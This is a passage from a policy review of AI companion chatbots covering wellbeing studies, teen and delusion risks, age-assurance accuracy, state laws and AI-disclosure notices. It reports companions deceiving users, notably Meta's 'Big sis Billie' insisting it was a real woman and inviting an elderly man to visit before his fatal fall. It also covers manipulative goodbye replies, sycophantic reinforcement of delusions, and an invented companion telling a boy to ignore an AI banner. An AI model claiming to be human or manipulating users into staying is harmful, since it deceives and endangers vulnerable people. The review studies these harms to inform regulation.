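The chats showed more companionship than participants reported. Only 12% chose companionship as their main reason for using Character.AI, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". The researchers measured wellbeing with six questions on topics including life satisfaction, mood and loneliness. People who used the app intensively reported higher wellbeing on the whole. Those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing, and the gap was wider among those who used it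 intensively or told it more about themselves.

To measure offline support, the researchers asked how many relatives and friends each participant could talk to about private matters. Participants with fewer of these close ties were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot and to confide in it. The gap in wellbeing was 0.22 when the researchers accounted for close ties, and 0.48 when they accounted for intensity of use instead. Having few close ties may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of companions.

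Zhang and colleagues also used the survey to test whether a companion makes up for missing friends. If it does, people with few close ties should benefit most. The researchers found no sign of this, and a further statistical test suggested that any such benefit was negligible.

The study's sample was limited to adults recruited through Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys. Participants had to have used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three characters, so the survey excluded people who tried the app and soon quit. Those who shared chats chose which ones to share.

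Several of the same researchers then followed Character.AI users for about a year, much longer than any of the trials, though this study was observational. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adults, of whom 439 answered again. How much people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later, but people who kept using them heavily had lower wellbeing and spent less time with others in person.

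Zhang and colleagues interpret this as displacement, in which time with a companion replaces time with people. The finding is the best support so far for the main argument behind a ban, but it is weak. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, along with that year's chatbot use and wellbeing. The data would look much the same if people had lost friends first and turned to chatbots afterwards.

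The estimated effect is also tiny. Someone whose chatbot use was one standard deviation above average would score about 0.02 standard deviations lower on wellbeing because of reduced contact with people. Because this is an average, a few users could still be seriously harmed. The estimate might also be too low, because the heaviest chatbot users at the start were less likely to return, and the researchers could only partly correct for this.

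### What is known about teenagers

No trial described here set out to study minors. The closest is the UBC trial, which studied first-term students barely older than the teenagers many laws aim to protect. The results from adults may not apply to 14-year-olds, because adolescents respond more strongly to social rewards.

The most detailed recent account of young users comes from Reddit, an online forum. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) draws on 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts, found by searching 895,600. Posters said chatbots comforted them, made them feel recognized, and gave them a place to explore their identity or rehearse difficult conversations. They also described attachments they could not control, chatbots taking the place of friends, and trouble at school.

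These quotations can't show how common any of those experiences is. People who post about their companion probably feel more strongly about it than most users do. The researchers then chose posts by keyword, with extra points for combinations such as attachment and distress, and told the model that extracted quotations to give priority to matters such as dependence, loneliness and difficulty stopping. Teenagers who use companions casually would hardly ever appear in this material.

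The ages are also estimates. A model classified each post by whether its author was likely to be 13 to 17, using clues such as mentions of parents and exams. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of those it labelled as relevant to teenagers were relevant, but it missed about a quarter of the relevant posts. The study is most useful as a list of what to measure in a proper study of teenagers.

Surveys suggest that teenagers who are already vulnerable are the most exposed. Neugnot-Cerioli cites a British survey in which 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said that talking to a chatbot felt like talking to a friend. Among children with special educational needs or certain health conditions, 50% said so. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that adolescents with more stress and poorer family relationships preferred a relational style. A child can feel that a chatbot is like a friend without being harmed,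 so these findings show only who would be affected if companions turned out to be harmful or helpful.

### People prone to delusions

Psychiatrists worry that a sycophantic chatbot could strengthen a delusion, for instance by helping a man decode the secret messages he believes his neighbours are sending him. This is plausible, and clinicians and journalists have described cases that seem to fit.

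Nobody knows how often companions harm their users. Researchers in Denmark searched the clinical notes of about 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them, most commonly by worsening delusions. The real number could be much higher, because doctors seldom ask about chatbots, or lower, because some of those patients might have become just as ill without one.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated from its own logs that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which at the time meant more than half a million people. But schizophrenia alone affects about 0.3% of people worldwide, so a product with hundreds of millions of users would have many conversations with people showing these signs even if it never made anyone worse. For a duty of care, the important fact is that the operator can now foresee these conversations, so it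 has a reason not to agree with a user's delusion whether or not its product caused it.

### Isolated adults

For adults with few friends, the evidence is mixed. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study that sorted companion users into types, including "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than others but showed more problematic use. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, argues that the same system intensifies whatever emotional state a person brings to it. Thirty interviews are too few to establish this, but if true, it would explain why some isolated people say a companion helps them greatly and others say they feel trapped by it.

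The UBC result is a better comparison for companions than having no company at all, because the researchers matched participants with a stranger, which a university or an app could also do. An isolated adult who can't get out, or who finds people frightening, may not be able to use such a service, so a companion could still be the best thing available. But *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* cites research which found that people often turned to companions out of loneliness and that continued use could isolate them further.

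### The study that would settle it

The ideal study would recruit teenagers who don't yet use a companion and randomly assign them to one of three groups for a year. One group would get a warm companion with memory and a persona, another a plain but kind chatbot, and the third a weekly text exchange with another teenager. Researchers would track loneliness, sleep, time with friends and difficulty stopping use, and keep measuring for several months after the chatbots were withdrawn.

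Such a trial would need about 1,600 people in each group at the end to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, which is small for one child but important across a country. If only 37% stayed to the end, as in the year-long Character.AI study, researchers would have to recruit about 4,300 per group. Even that would be too small to detect the rarest harms. Detecting a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 would take roughly 235,000 teenagers in each group.

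An ethics committee would be unlikely to approve the most informative version of such a study. US rules on research with children allow only slightly more than minimal risk when a study offers the child no direct benefit, and they normally require a parent's permission and the child's agreement. Researchers would have to exclude suicidal teenagers, the users people worry about most, or monitor them so closely that the companion no longer resembled the real product. After 1 January, giving minors the warm version of the companion in New York might also be illegal.

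Operators face fewer obstacles. Chai has already experimented on its live users with changes meant to prolong use. A company could run the opposite experiment with much less risk by removing manipulative farewells or daily rewards for a random half of its users and asking everyone how they were sleeping. Such an experiment would be hard to object to ethically if users agreed to take part and independent researchers could publish the results.

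Researchers could also use the new state laws to study the effects of companions without exposing anyone to additional risk. When New York's restrictions begin, they could compare teenagers there with teenagers in states that have no such rules. The comparison would be imperfect, because some New Yorkers will get around the restrictions and the two groups may differ in other ways. Researchers would also have to ask both groups how they are doing before the law takes effect, which is less than four weeks away.

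## Can operators tell who is a minor at an acceptable cost?

Any rule that treats teenagers differently from adults works only if operators can tell which users are teenagers. Software can usually distinguish a 12-year-old from a 30-year-old, but without an identity document it can't reliably distinguish a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. An operator therefore has to choose between missing some minors and treating some adults as children. Age checks also collect personal data, and a teenager who fails one may switch to an app with fewer safeguards.

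### How each method works

A trial for the Australian Government assessed more than 60 age-assurance technologies from 48 vendors. The government concluded that age checks were practical, though no single method suited every case.

The simplest method is self-declaration, which asks the user only for a birth date. It misses children who lie. In 2022 the British regulator Ofcom reported that about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile were listed as 18 or over. Lying takes seconds, and a child the app refuses can often try again with an earlier birth year.

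Facial age estimation starts with a selfie. The app may ask the user to turn their head, to check that it is filming a live person and not a photo. A model trained on faces of known age then estimates the user's age, for example as 19.4, and the app compares the estimate with a cut-off.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, tests age-estimation algorithms that companies submit. NIST reports in its slides that several of the better ones have average errors of about three years. If errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, that average implies a standard deviation of about 3.8 years. With a cut-off of 18, about 40% of people who had just turned 17 would then pass as adults, and about 40% of those who had just turned 19 would fail.

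Operators can let fewer minors through by raising the cut-off. Under a "Challenge 25" policy, anyone who looks younger than 25 has to prove their age another way. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) measures how often algorithms judge people aged 14 to 17 to be over 25. By May 2026 the best rate was 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. In the first round two years earlier, Biometric Update reported a best rate of 4.7% and a worst of 35.3%. A higher cut-off also means that more young adults need a second check. On the same bell curve, nearly 80% of people who had just turned 22 would look younger than 25.

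Face-based age checks may perform worse on real selfies than in NIST's tests (2026), which use photos from visa offices, immigration interviews, border crossings and police stations. The tests also don't cover whether a system can spot a fake face. In July 2025, British users fooled the face check on the chat platform Discord with a video game character. These checks also collect an image of the user's face, though some vendors process it on the user's own phone.

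Age inference uses behaviour to predict whether a user is a minor. The operator trains a model on accounts whose owners' ages it knows, then uses it to estimate the probability that each of its other accounts belongs to a minor. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part E* lists signals such as school year, transaction history, email metadata and patterns of device use. A teenager would find it harder to disguise months of habits than to give a false birthday, but could start again with a new account. The model may also misclassify an adult as a minor, such as a teacher who asks about fractions every evening. The method requires no camera or new documents, but it does use private conversations for a new purpose.

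For a document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence. Software looks for signs of forgery, reads the birth date and compares the photo with a selfie. A genuine document that belongs to the user shows whether they are 18, even on the day before their birthday. Errors come from forged or borrowed documents and from misread images, so there is no single error rate for users near 18. This method is the hardest to evade and collects the most personal data, often including a name, an address and a document number as well as a face.

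The fifth method takes the user's age from the device or app store. Under California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, the person setting up a phone or computer enters the user's age or birth date. The operating system turns it into one of four brackets (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult), and each app requests the bracket. The app learns very little about the user, and a parent enters the age only once. But the age is still self-declared, and a child who uses her mother's old tablet will look like an adult to every app on it. The method is too new to have a published error rate.

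### Why many flagged users would be adults

Suppose an app has a million users, of whom 10% are minors, and a classifier correctly flags 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It flags 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, and misses 10,000 minors. One in three flagged users is an adult, despite the 5% error rate, because adults outnumber minors by nine to one.

The operator also decides how high the classifier's confidence score must be before the app flags someone. The table shows possible results for this imaginary classifier at three settings.

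| Setting | Minors found | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Adults as a share of flagged users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag only when fairly sure | 73,000 | 27,000 | 9,000 | 11% |
| Middle setting | 90,000 | 10,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| Flag when in doubt | 97,000 | 3,000 | 135,000 | 58% |

The most cautious setting finds 7,000 more minors than the middle one but also flags 90,000 more adults, about 13 for each extra minor. That may be a fair tradeoff if a flagged adult only loses flirtatious replies until she proves her age, but it is much less fair if she loses access to a companion she has talked to for two years.

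The share of flagged users who are adults also depends on how many of the app's users are minors. On a romance app where only 2% of users are minors, the middle setting would flag 18,000 minors and 49,000 adults, so nearly three in four flagged users would be adults. Appeals can correct many of these mistakes, but only for adults willing to appeal. If two-thirds of the 45,000 adults in the original example proved their age, 15,000 would still be using the version for teenagers.

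### How ChatGPT predicts age

The largest operator relies mainly on behaviour to estimate age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, published in January 2026 when the feature began to roll out, describes a model that uses how long an account has existed, when its owner is active, how use changes over time and what age the user gave. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a user talks about. Predictions can change, so the system may reclassify someone who has used the adult version for months.

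If the model predicts that a user may be under 18, the account stays open but switches to ChatGPT for Teens, which restricts sexual, romantic and violent role-play, among other things. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that users who give an age between 13 and 17 also go straight into this version. When the system moves someone out of the adult version, they receive an email and a prompt to verify their age.

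An adult wrongly flagged as a minor can appeal through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, ChatGPT removes the restrictions and stops predicting that account's age. In January, OpenAI promised that these users would "always have a fast, simple way" to appeal. Its help page now says that verification is not available for every account, but that anyone moved out of the adult version can use it at any time.

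OpenAI gives no accuracy figure in these documents, but the Wall Street Journal reported that the company's system at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system would be foolproof. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* puts the number of under-age users at about 100 million a week, so a 12% error rate would give about 12 million of them adult settings.

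The 12% figure dates from before the spring of 2026, and the system may have improved since. It also leaves out adults wrongly flagged as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were stuck in the teenage version and resented having to give more personal details to get out. Without knowing the share of adults wrongly flagged, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its classifier is weak or is good but set to flag users less readily.

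An outside test in September raised a more basic problem. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then wrote as young teenagers, sending about 1,000 prompts over seven days. They mentioned puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing lifts from their parents. Some said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies but never moved an account to the teenage version or asked for proof of age.

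A few new accounts can't show how often the system fails, and it might have identified real teenagers after several months. But OpenAI wrote in January that it defaults to the safer version when its information is incomplete, and that default seems clearly to apply to a week-old account whose owner claims to be both 19 and 13. The system may also not assess some users at all. After the August launch, Common Sense Media noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew how well it detected teenagers who were logged out.

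### What the laws require operators to find out

A law that applies only when an operator knows a user is a minor gives the operator a reason not to ask users their age. Lawmakers have tried different ways of removing that incentive in newer laws.

| Law | What the operator must do about age |
|---|---|
| California's SB 243, until Adam's Law replaces its rules for minors | Protect users it knows are minors |
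| Most of the 12 state laws in force or due by 2027 | Protect users it knows, or has reason to know, are minors |
| Colorado | Also use commercially reasonable methods to estimate age |
| Georgia | The same, but only in proportion to the risk that users reach features that may produce sexually explicit content |
| New York's S9051B | Keep the prohibited features off until an approved check finds that the user is not a minor |
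| Adam's Law in California | Use the device's age signal, or protect everyone as a child |
| GUARD Act (a federal bill) | Verify the age of everyone who uses a companion |

Operators could still argue about which age-check method meets the "commercially reasonable" standard that Tobey and colleagues found in Colorado and Georgia. The operator of a small app might defend a cheap face check that misses many 17-year-olds, but a company with OpenAI's resources would find the same choice harder to defend.

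New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) is more specific. It lets an operator accept a typed age only from someone who says they are a minor. Until the attorney general's rules on age checks take effect, the operator must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. A face scan would meet that requirement. The operator must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires keeping it, and may not use it for anything else. Persona can hold a ChatGPT user's selfie or document for up to seven days, so OpenAI may need faster deletion for New Yorkers.

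The New York law defines a covered minor as one whose age the operator actually knows, so an operator that used an approved method and mistook a 15-year-old for an adult has probably not broken it. If the teenager later typed that she was 15 and the chatbot acknowledged it, the attorney general could argue that the operator then knew her age.

California relies first on an age signal from the user's device. If an operator can't get one, for instance because someone uses a website instead of an app, Adam's Law refers it to the age test in the state's social media law, which requires a reasonable determination of the user's age. According to the text on GovBuddy, an operator that treated everyone as a child could not change the default settings until it actually knew that a user was an adult. Adults would then have a two-hour daily limit unless they proved their age, so few large operators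 are likely to choose this option. The law also requires operators to publish a general description of their age checks, but not their error rates.

### Australia's codes and the Replika fine

Australia regulates companions mainly by what they can produce. In September 2025, its online safety regulator, eSafety, registered industry codes that cover AI companions, and they took effect in March 2026. A service that could give children sexual material, or material encouraging suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, must use age assurance before allowing access to that material, and a typed birth date is not enough. Breaches can bring penalties of up to A$49.5 million. A 15-year-old can therefore use a companion that calls itself her friend, provided it can't produce the restricted material.

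In April 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the operator of Replika, €5 million, partly for failing to check users' ages. Luka had said that minors could not use Replika, but when the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data in 2023, the app had no mechanism to keep them out. Luka later added age checks, which the authority found still deficient. The authority also found that Luka had lacked a proper legal basis for processing users' data.

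### Privacy and exclusion

Opponents object that an age check makes every user identify themselves so that the operator can find the minority who are underage. Unlike showing a driving licence in a shop, an online check can create a record that connects a person's real name with their most private conversations. In October 2025, Discord disclosed that attackers who had breached an outside customer-service provider may have obtained the identity documents of about 70,000 users, many of whom had been appealing decisions about their age. Biometric Update reported that some vendors in the Australian trial were building tools that would let regulators, police or coroners retrace people's age checks.

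Defenders reply that a well-designed check keeps identity documents separate from chats. Persona sees the document but not the chats, while OpenAI sees the chats and receives only a birth date or an age estimate. That reduces the harm from any one breach, though Discord users' data was also exposed through an outside company. Deleting documents promptly helps more, because attackers can't steal deleted documents. But auditors can't re-examine them either, so an operator would need to record the method and result of each check to show that its system works.

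Privacy can also conflict with accuracy. In NIST's slides, one leading algorithm's average error fell from 3.0 to 2.0 years when it could compare a new photo with an earlier one of the same person at a known age. That improvement requires someone to keep the earlier photo.

Other critics worry about the people these checks shut out. Some adults have no current identity document, and estimating age from a face works better for some people than for others. In the May 2026 tests, one of the best algorithms rejected 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men who were old enough to pass. The Free Speech Union of Australia, an advocacy group, re-analysed the Australian trial's data and alleges that age estimation failed for First Nations people and that the trial produced no evidence about disabled people. It also alleges that one recommended system would treat more than 40% of 10-year-olds as over 16.

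That last figure is hard to reconcile with the official report, which, according to Biometric Update, found that estimates were most uncertain within two or three years of the age limit and that errors became very rare beyond a reasonable buffer. The group campaigns on the issue and its analysis is preliminary, but a large gap between two readings of the same trial is a good reason to publish results for each system and each group of users. New York's requirement of several methods partly addresses exclusion, since someone whose face the software misjudges can try another method, but it does little for an adult who looks 16 and has no identity document.

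Operators could avoid much of this cost by checking fewer people. They can remove manipulative replies to goodbyes for everyone, without checking anyone's age. They could then check ages only for features that many adults want and minors should not have, such as sexual role-play. New York's list is too broad for this because it includes memory of personal matters and opinions about poems, which adults will reasonably want to keep.

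### Whether gating protects minors or moves them elsewhere

Regulators often measure age checks by the number of accounts they remove. Meta blocked more than 750,000 accounts belonging to under-16s in Australia, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. This figure shows that a large company can enforce an age limit at scale, but it doesn't show what the children did after they were blocked.

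Age checks could push users toward companion apps that don't comply, as seems to have happened with pornography sites. In US states that had introduced age checks for pornography, a 2025 study by David Lang and colleagues found that Google searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for a large site that did not comply rose by 48%. Searches are an imperfect measure of visits, and most of the people searching were probably adults. Teenagers attached to a particular character may also be less willing to switch than people looking for a video. Still, companion apps are easy to find, and many small ones will attract little attention from regulators.

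Age checks could reduce teenagers' use of AI companions and still expose them to more harmful replies. In an invented example, a group of teenagers spends 500 hours a week with companions on a large app, which gives one harmful reply per 100 hours. After the app introduces age checks, they spend 100 hours a week there and 300 on a smaller app that gives three harmful replies per 100 hours. Their total use falls by a fifth, but the number of harmful replies they receive doubles from 5 a week to 10.

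In general, if d is the share of blocked hours that moves to other apps, and r is how many times more often those apps give harmful replies, gating reduces harmful replies only if:

d × r < 1

In the example, 300 of the 400 blocked hours moved to the smaller app, which gave harmful replies at three times the rate, so d × r was 2.25. With an app that bad, gating would reduce harmful replies only if less than a third of the hours moved. Someone who thinks the relationship itself is the danger would count total hours instead, and would regard the same gate as a modest success because total hours fell by 100.

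Researchers could measure whether age checks reduce minors' total use of companion apps and the number of harmful replies they receive. Phone usage logs, collected with the agreement of teenagers and their parents, would show which apps gained the hours that apps with age checks lost. Testers could then run the same scripted conversations on each app, as researchers already do with general-purpose models, and count the harmful replies. Age checks would have protected minors if both measures fell across all apps, compared with similar teenagers in states without the checks. If use fell only on the apps that check ages, the checks would mainly have moved teenagers to other apps.

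## Does telling users they are talking to a machine protect them?

Telling users that they are talking to a machine requires no age check and costs an operator almost nothing. All 12 state laws that Tobey and colleagues compared require some form of this notice.

Policymakers have hoped these notices would do three things. The most modest is to keep people from mistaking software for a person. New York's governor also wanted the notices to break up long sessions. Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, a reprint of the official announcement, lists the reminders under "Interrupt extended use". Washington's legislators also hoped to weaken attachment. Their findings, in Washington State Legislature's *An Act Relating to regulation of artificial intelligence companion chatbots* (2026), warn that blurring the line between human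 and machine could lead to emotional dependency.

A notice could prevent deception, interrupt long sessions or reduce attachment without doing the other two. A 15-year-old may know that a character is software and still talk to it until two in the morning. To test all three effects, researchers have to ask users what they believe, measure how long their sessions last, and follow them for weeks to see whether their attachment changes.

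### Who has to receive a notice

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of SB 243, requires a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. An earlier draft would have given every user a notice at the start and every three hours, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Oregon and Connecticut also use a reasonable-person test. The test makes some sense, since someone who has just paid for an "AI girlfriend" has little need for a notice. But it depends on what an ordinary user would think, rather than what the users most likely to be confused would think. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) points out that the law doesn't explain how to apply the test, and suggests that companies worried about lawsuits may want to display the notice anyway.

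New York and Washington avoid the problem by requiring a notice for everyone at the start of an interaction.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with AI. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that a recent package of amendments postponed the act's rules for high-risk systems but did not change the chatbot notice. Users must receive the notice by their first interaction, and Covington notes that the Commission's draft guidelines expressly include AI companions. No notice is required if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI, though the act's preamble adds that companies should take account of age and disability if their system is meant for vulnerable groups. Article 50 does not require reminders after the first notice.

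Most of the 12 American states with companion chatbot laws require periodic reminders that the user is talking to a machine. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists Colorado, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island as requiring a reminder every three hours for all users, while California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require one only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require one every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. Sources disagree about Georgia. MultiState lists it as requiring a reminder every three hours for all users, but Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) and the Future of Privacy Forum report an hourly interval for minors there.

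### Nine conversations of twenty minutes

Suppose a 15-year-old talks to her companion for three hours in one day, in nine separate 20-minute conversations spread from before school until midnight. The operator knows her age. Whether she sees a reminder that she is talking to a machine depends on the exact wording of each law.

| Law | First notice | Reminders for minors | What she would see |
|---|---|---|---|
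| California's SB 243 | Yes, for known minors | Every three hours for "continuing" interactions | Probably no reminder |
| New York | Yes, but no more than once a day | Every three hours for "continuing" interactions | Probably one notice in the morning |
| Oregon, from January | Yes, for known or suspected minors | "Every three hours of interaction" | Perhaps one reminder, as the ninth chat ends |
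| Washington, from January | Yes, at the start of "the interaction" | Every hour of "continuous" interaction | Nine notices if each chat is a new interaction |
| Connecticut, from January | Only if a reasonable person would think it human | Hourly in "continuous" interaction, or a notice that is always visible | One notice, or a permanent one |
| EU, Article 50 | Yes, unless obvious | None | One notice on first use, at most |

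California, New York, Washington and Connecticut don't define a continuing or continuous interaction. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) notes that it is unclear how long a pause would reset the timer under California's law, and Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* finds the same gap in New York's. An operator could decide that five minutes of silence ends an interaction. The timer would then restart for a girl who chats all evening but stops to brush her teeth.

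Oregon's *Enrolled Senate Bill 1546* comes closest to covering her, because three hours "of interaction" could mean a running total. Washington's *SHB 2225*, an earlier draft of that state's law, would clearly have covered her by requiring a notice at every new session, but legislators removed that line. Counting a day's total isn't difficult. California's two-hour daily limit, which begins in July 2027, does so and would stop her after the sixth chat. Before that limit begins, Adam's Law removes SB 243's three-hour reminder for minors in January.

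### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

A notice helps most when the user believes they are talking to a person. In a 2019 experiment, the marketing researcher Xueming Luo and colleagues studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. A chatbot that did not disclose that it was a machine sold as well as skilled human staff. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. Unlike those customers, most companion users have chosen to talk to a machine, though not all of them understand what they chose.

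Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, had lived with cognitive difficulties since a stroke at 68. In March 2025 he was exchanging romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot character created by Meta. Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025) reports that the chatbot repeatedly assured him it was a real woman, invited him to its apartment and gave him an address. Harrison Dupré's *Man Falls in Love With an AI Chatbot* quotes one message: "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" Wongbandue hurried out in the dark with a suitcase to catch a train, fell on the way, and died of his injuries three days later. The Decoder's *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users and result in real-world harm* recounts that his daughter Julie told Reuters she could understand a company wanting a user's attention, but that it was "insane"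 for a bot to tell him to come and visit.

Meta had given him a notice. Reuters' full investigation found a line at the top of the conversation stating that AI generated the messages, but the character's first few messages had pushed it off the screen. A law requiring a single notice at the start, like Article 50, might therefore have changed nothing for him. Connecticut's permanently visible notice would have had a better chance of working. A reasonable-person test could have exempted the chatbot from giving any notice, if a court thought that most people would realize it was a machine.

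A rule against claiming to be human would have applied most directly to Wongbandue's case. Nobody can know whether an honest answer would have kept him at home, but he set out to meet a woman who did not exist after the chatbot had repeatedly told him she was real.

### Why a banner and a character can contradict each other

The app's ordinary code displays the banner, while a language model writes the character's replies. Unless the app also adds the banner's text to the model's input, the model has no record that the user saw it. The persona may also include an instruction never to break character.

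In an invented example, a boy sees a banner saying that he is chatting with AI. He asks his companion whether that is true, and it replies, "Ignore that, everyone gets it. I'm right here." The reply is a plausible continuation of the story so far. The operator may have met its duty to display a notice, but the boy trusts his companion more than the banner, and the companion has contradicted it.

Character.AI displayed a line above every chat stating that everything the characters said was made up. Megan Garcia's lawsuit alleged that her son, Sewell, believed the characters were real anyway. Kevin Roose, who wrote about the case for the *New York Times* in October 2024, reported that Sewell knew he was talking to software but became attached to it. Depending on which account is right, the warning either failed to overcome what the characters wrote or repeated something Sewell already knew.

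Washington's law addresses the contradiction by requiring operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, including when a user asks, or from contradicting the notice in any other way. Tobey and colleagues single Washington out for applying this rule to users of every age, but the act passed by the Connecticut General Assembly contains almost the same rule, also without an age limit. To comply, an operator could place an instruction above every persona telling the model to answer honestly when asked if it is human, and have a second model check replies before users see them.

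The ban's scope is less clear. The companion that told a lonely traveller it had eaten at a nearby restaurant on a business trip never claimed to be human, but its reply implied that it could eat, which conflicted with any notice that it was a machine. "I missed you" is harder to classify, and many affectionate replies would probably still be allowed. Washington's text also makes no exception for fiction. If an adult asks for a detective story, the detective may not be allowed to call himself a man, unless courts decide that such a character's lines don't count as the companion claiming to be human.

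### Whether reminders shorten sessions

Gambling sites offer the closest evidence on whether a pop-up makes people stop. The psychologists Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths (2015) studied a site that interrupted players after 1,000 consecutive slot-machine games. With a plain message, about 0.7% of those sessions ended at the pop-up. When the message also said that few people gambled for so long and mentioned common false beliefs about winning, the share rose to about 1.4%, so more than 98% of sessions still continued.

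Companion users may respond to break reminders more readily than gamblers, since they have no losses to win back. But a companion app, unlike a slot machine, can send messages urging users to stay. A girl who sees a reminder and starts to say goodbye may then receive the "one more thing" reply, which kept people talking in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. A reminder is unlikely to achieve much if the app's next message undermines it. OpenAI began showing break reminders in long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025, so it should already have data on whether they work.

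### Whether reminders weaken attachment or hurt the attached

Communication and public health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo doubt that reminders weaken attachment. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their opinion paper, which *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published in February 2026. They argue that people who seek out a chatbot for conversation already know what it is, so their attachment doesn't depend on a mistake that a notice could correct. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) similarly draws on attachment theory to argue that people become attached to partners who seem safe and reliable. A companion is available at any hour and never gets annoyed, partly because it isn't human, so the reminder repeats part of what attracts some users to the product.

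Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also fear that reminders could do harm. Someone who talks to a companion because she has nobody else may feel more alone each time the app reminds her that it isn't human. The risk probably depends on the subject and would be lower in less emotional conversations, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*. Campos-Castillo also mentions a young person who died by suicide and whose final message spoke of wanting to join the chatbot in its reality. That message suggests that knowing a companion isn't human can be painful, but it does not show that a reminder contributed to the death.

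In 2018 Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner had 98 people confide in a partner described as either a chatbot or a person. A human wrote the replies in both cases, and people benefited equally whichever they believed they were talking to. This supports the view that knowing about the machine does little to weaken its appeal. Matan Rubin and colleagues reported evidence against that view in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. In nine experiments, more than 6,000 participants read AI-written replies labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. They found the replies less empathic and less supportive when they thought an AI had written them.

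Both results could be true, because Ho's participants rated how they felt after talking for a while and Rubin's judged the replies themselves. If a label does make the replies less comforting, that supports both sides of the argument, because it might loosen a teenager's attachment but also take some comfort from an isolated woman who has no other source of it.

The adolescents in Kim's study also felt less close to a chatbot that disclaimed feelings, though its style differed in other ways. The new laws will interrupt people who have been attached to a companion for months, which none of these experiments did. According to Michigan State University (2026), Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to study this, including how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best.

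Reminding users of other people might work better than reminding them that they are talking to a machine. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* notes that in the 21-day trial by Guingrich and Graziano, participants who wanted more social connection saw the chatbot as more human. In 2016, the psychologist Jennifer Bartz and colleagues found that lonely people were more inclined to see human qualities in gadgets, and that thinking about a close, supportive relationship reduced this tendency. A message such as "You mentioned Leila. Have you talked to her today?" may therefore do more than "I am an AI", but it would be cruel to show it to a teenager who has just lost her only friend.

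The possible harm is a reason to be careful with repeated reminders. It is a much weaker objection to a notice at sign-up, and an even weaker one to an honest answer when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Legislators could ban AI companions from claiming to be human without requiring hourly reminders.

### A trial of reminder designs

Washington and Oregon will soon allow a rough comparison of reminder frequencies. From 1 January 2027, when both states' laws start, minors will get reminders every hour in Washington and every three hours in Oregon. Oregon's original bill, *SB 1546*, had also proposed hourly reminders. Gluck expects that some operators may find it simpler to show everyone an hourly notice, which would erase the difference in frequency. Washington's law also restricts manipulative design, so researchers could not be sure that the reminders had caused any difference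 in outcomes between the states.

A randomised trial could separate the effects. Researchers would recruit people who already use a companion and vary three things independently for three months:

- an hourly notice that the companion is not human
- a prompt to take a break after each hour of the day's total use, with no mention of machines
- a rule that the character answers honestly about what it is and never contradicts a notice

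The possible combinations of these three, including none, make eight groups. Researchers would ask participants whether the character could have feelings or meet them, and measure how hard they found it to stop. They would use phone logs to measure sleep and time on all companion apps. Participants would also give a quick mood rating soon after each notice, and those in groups without notices would do so at matching times.

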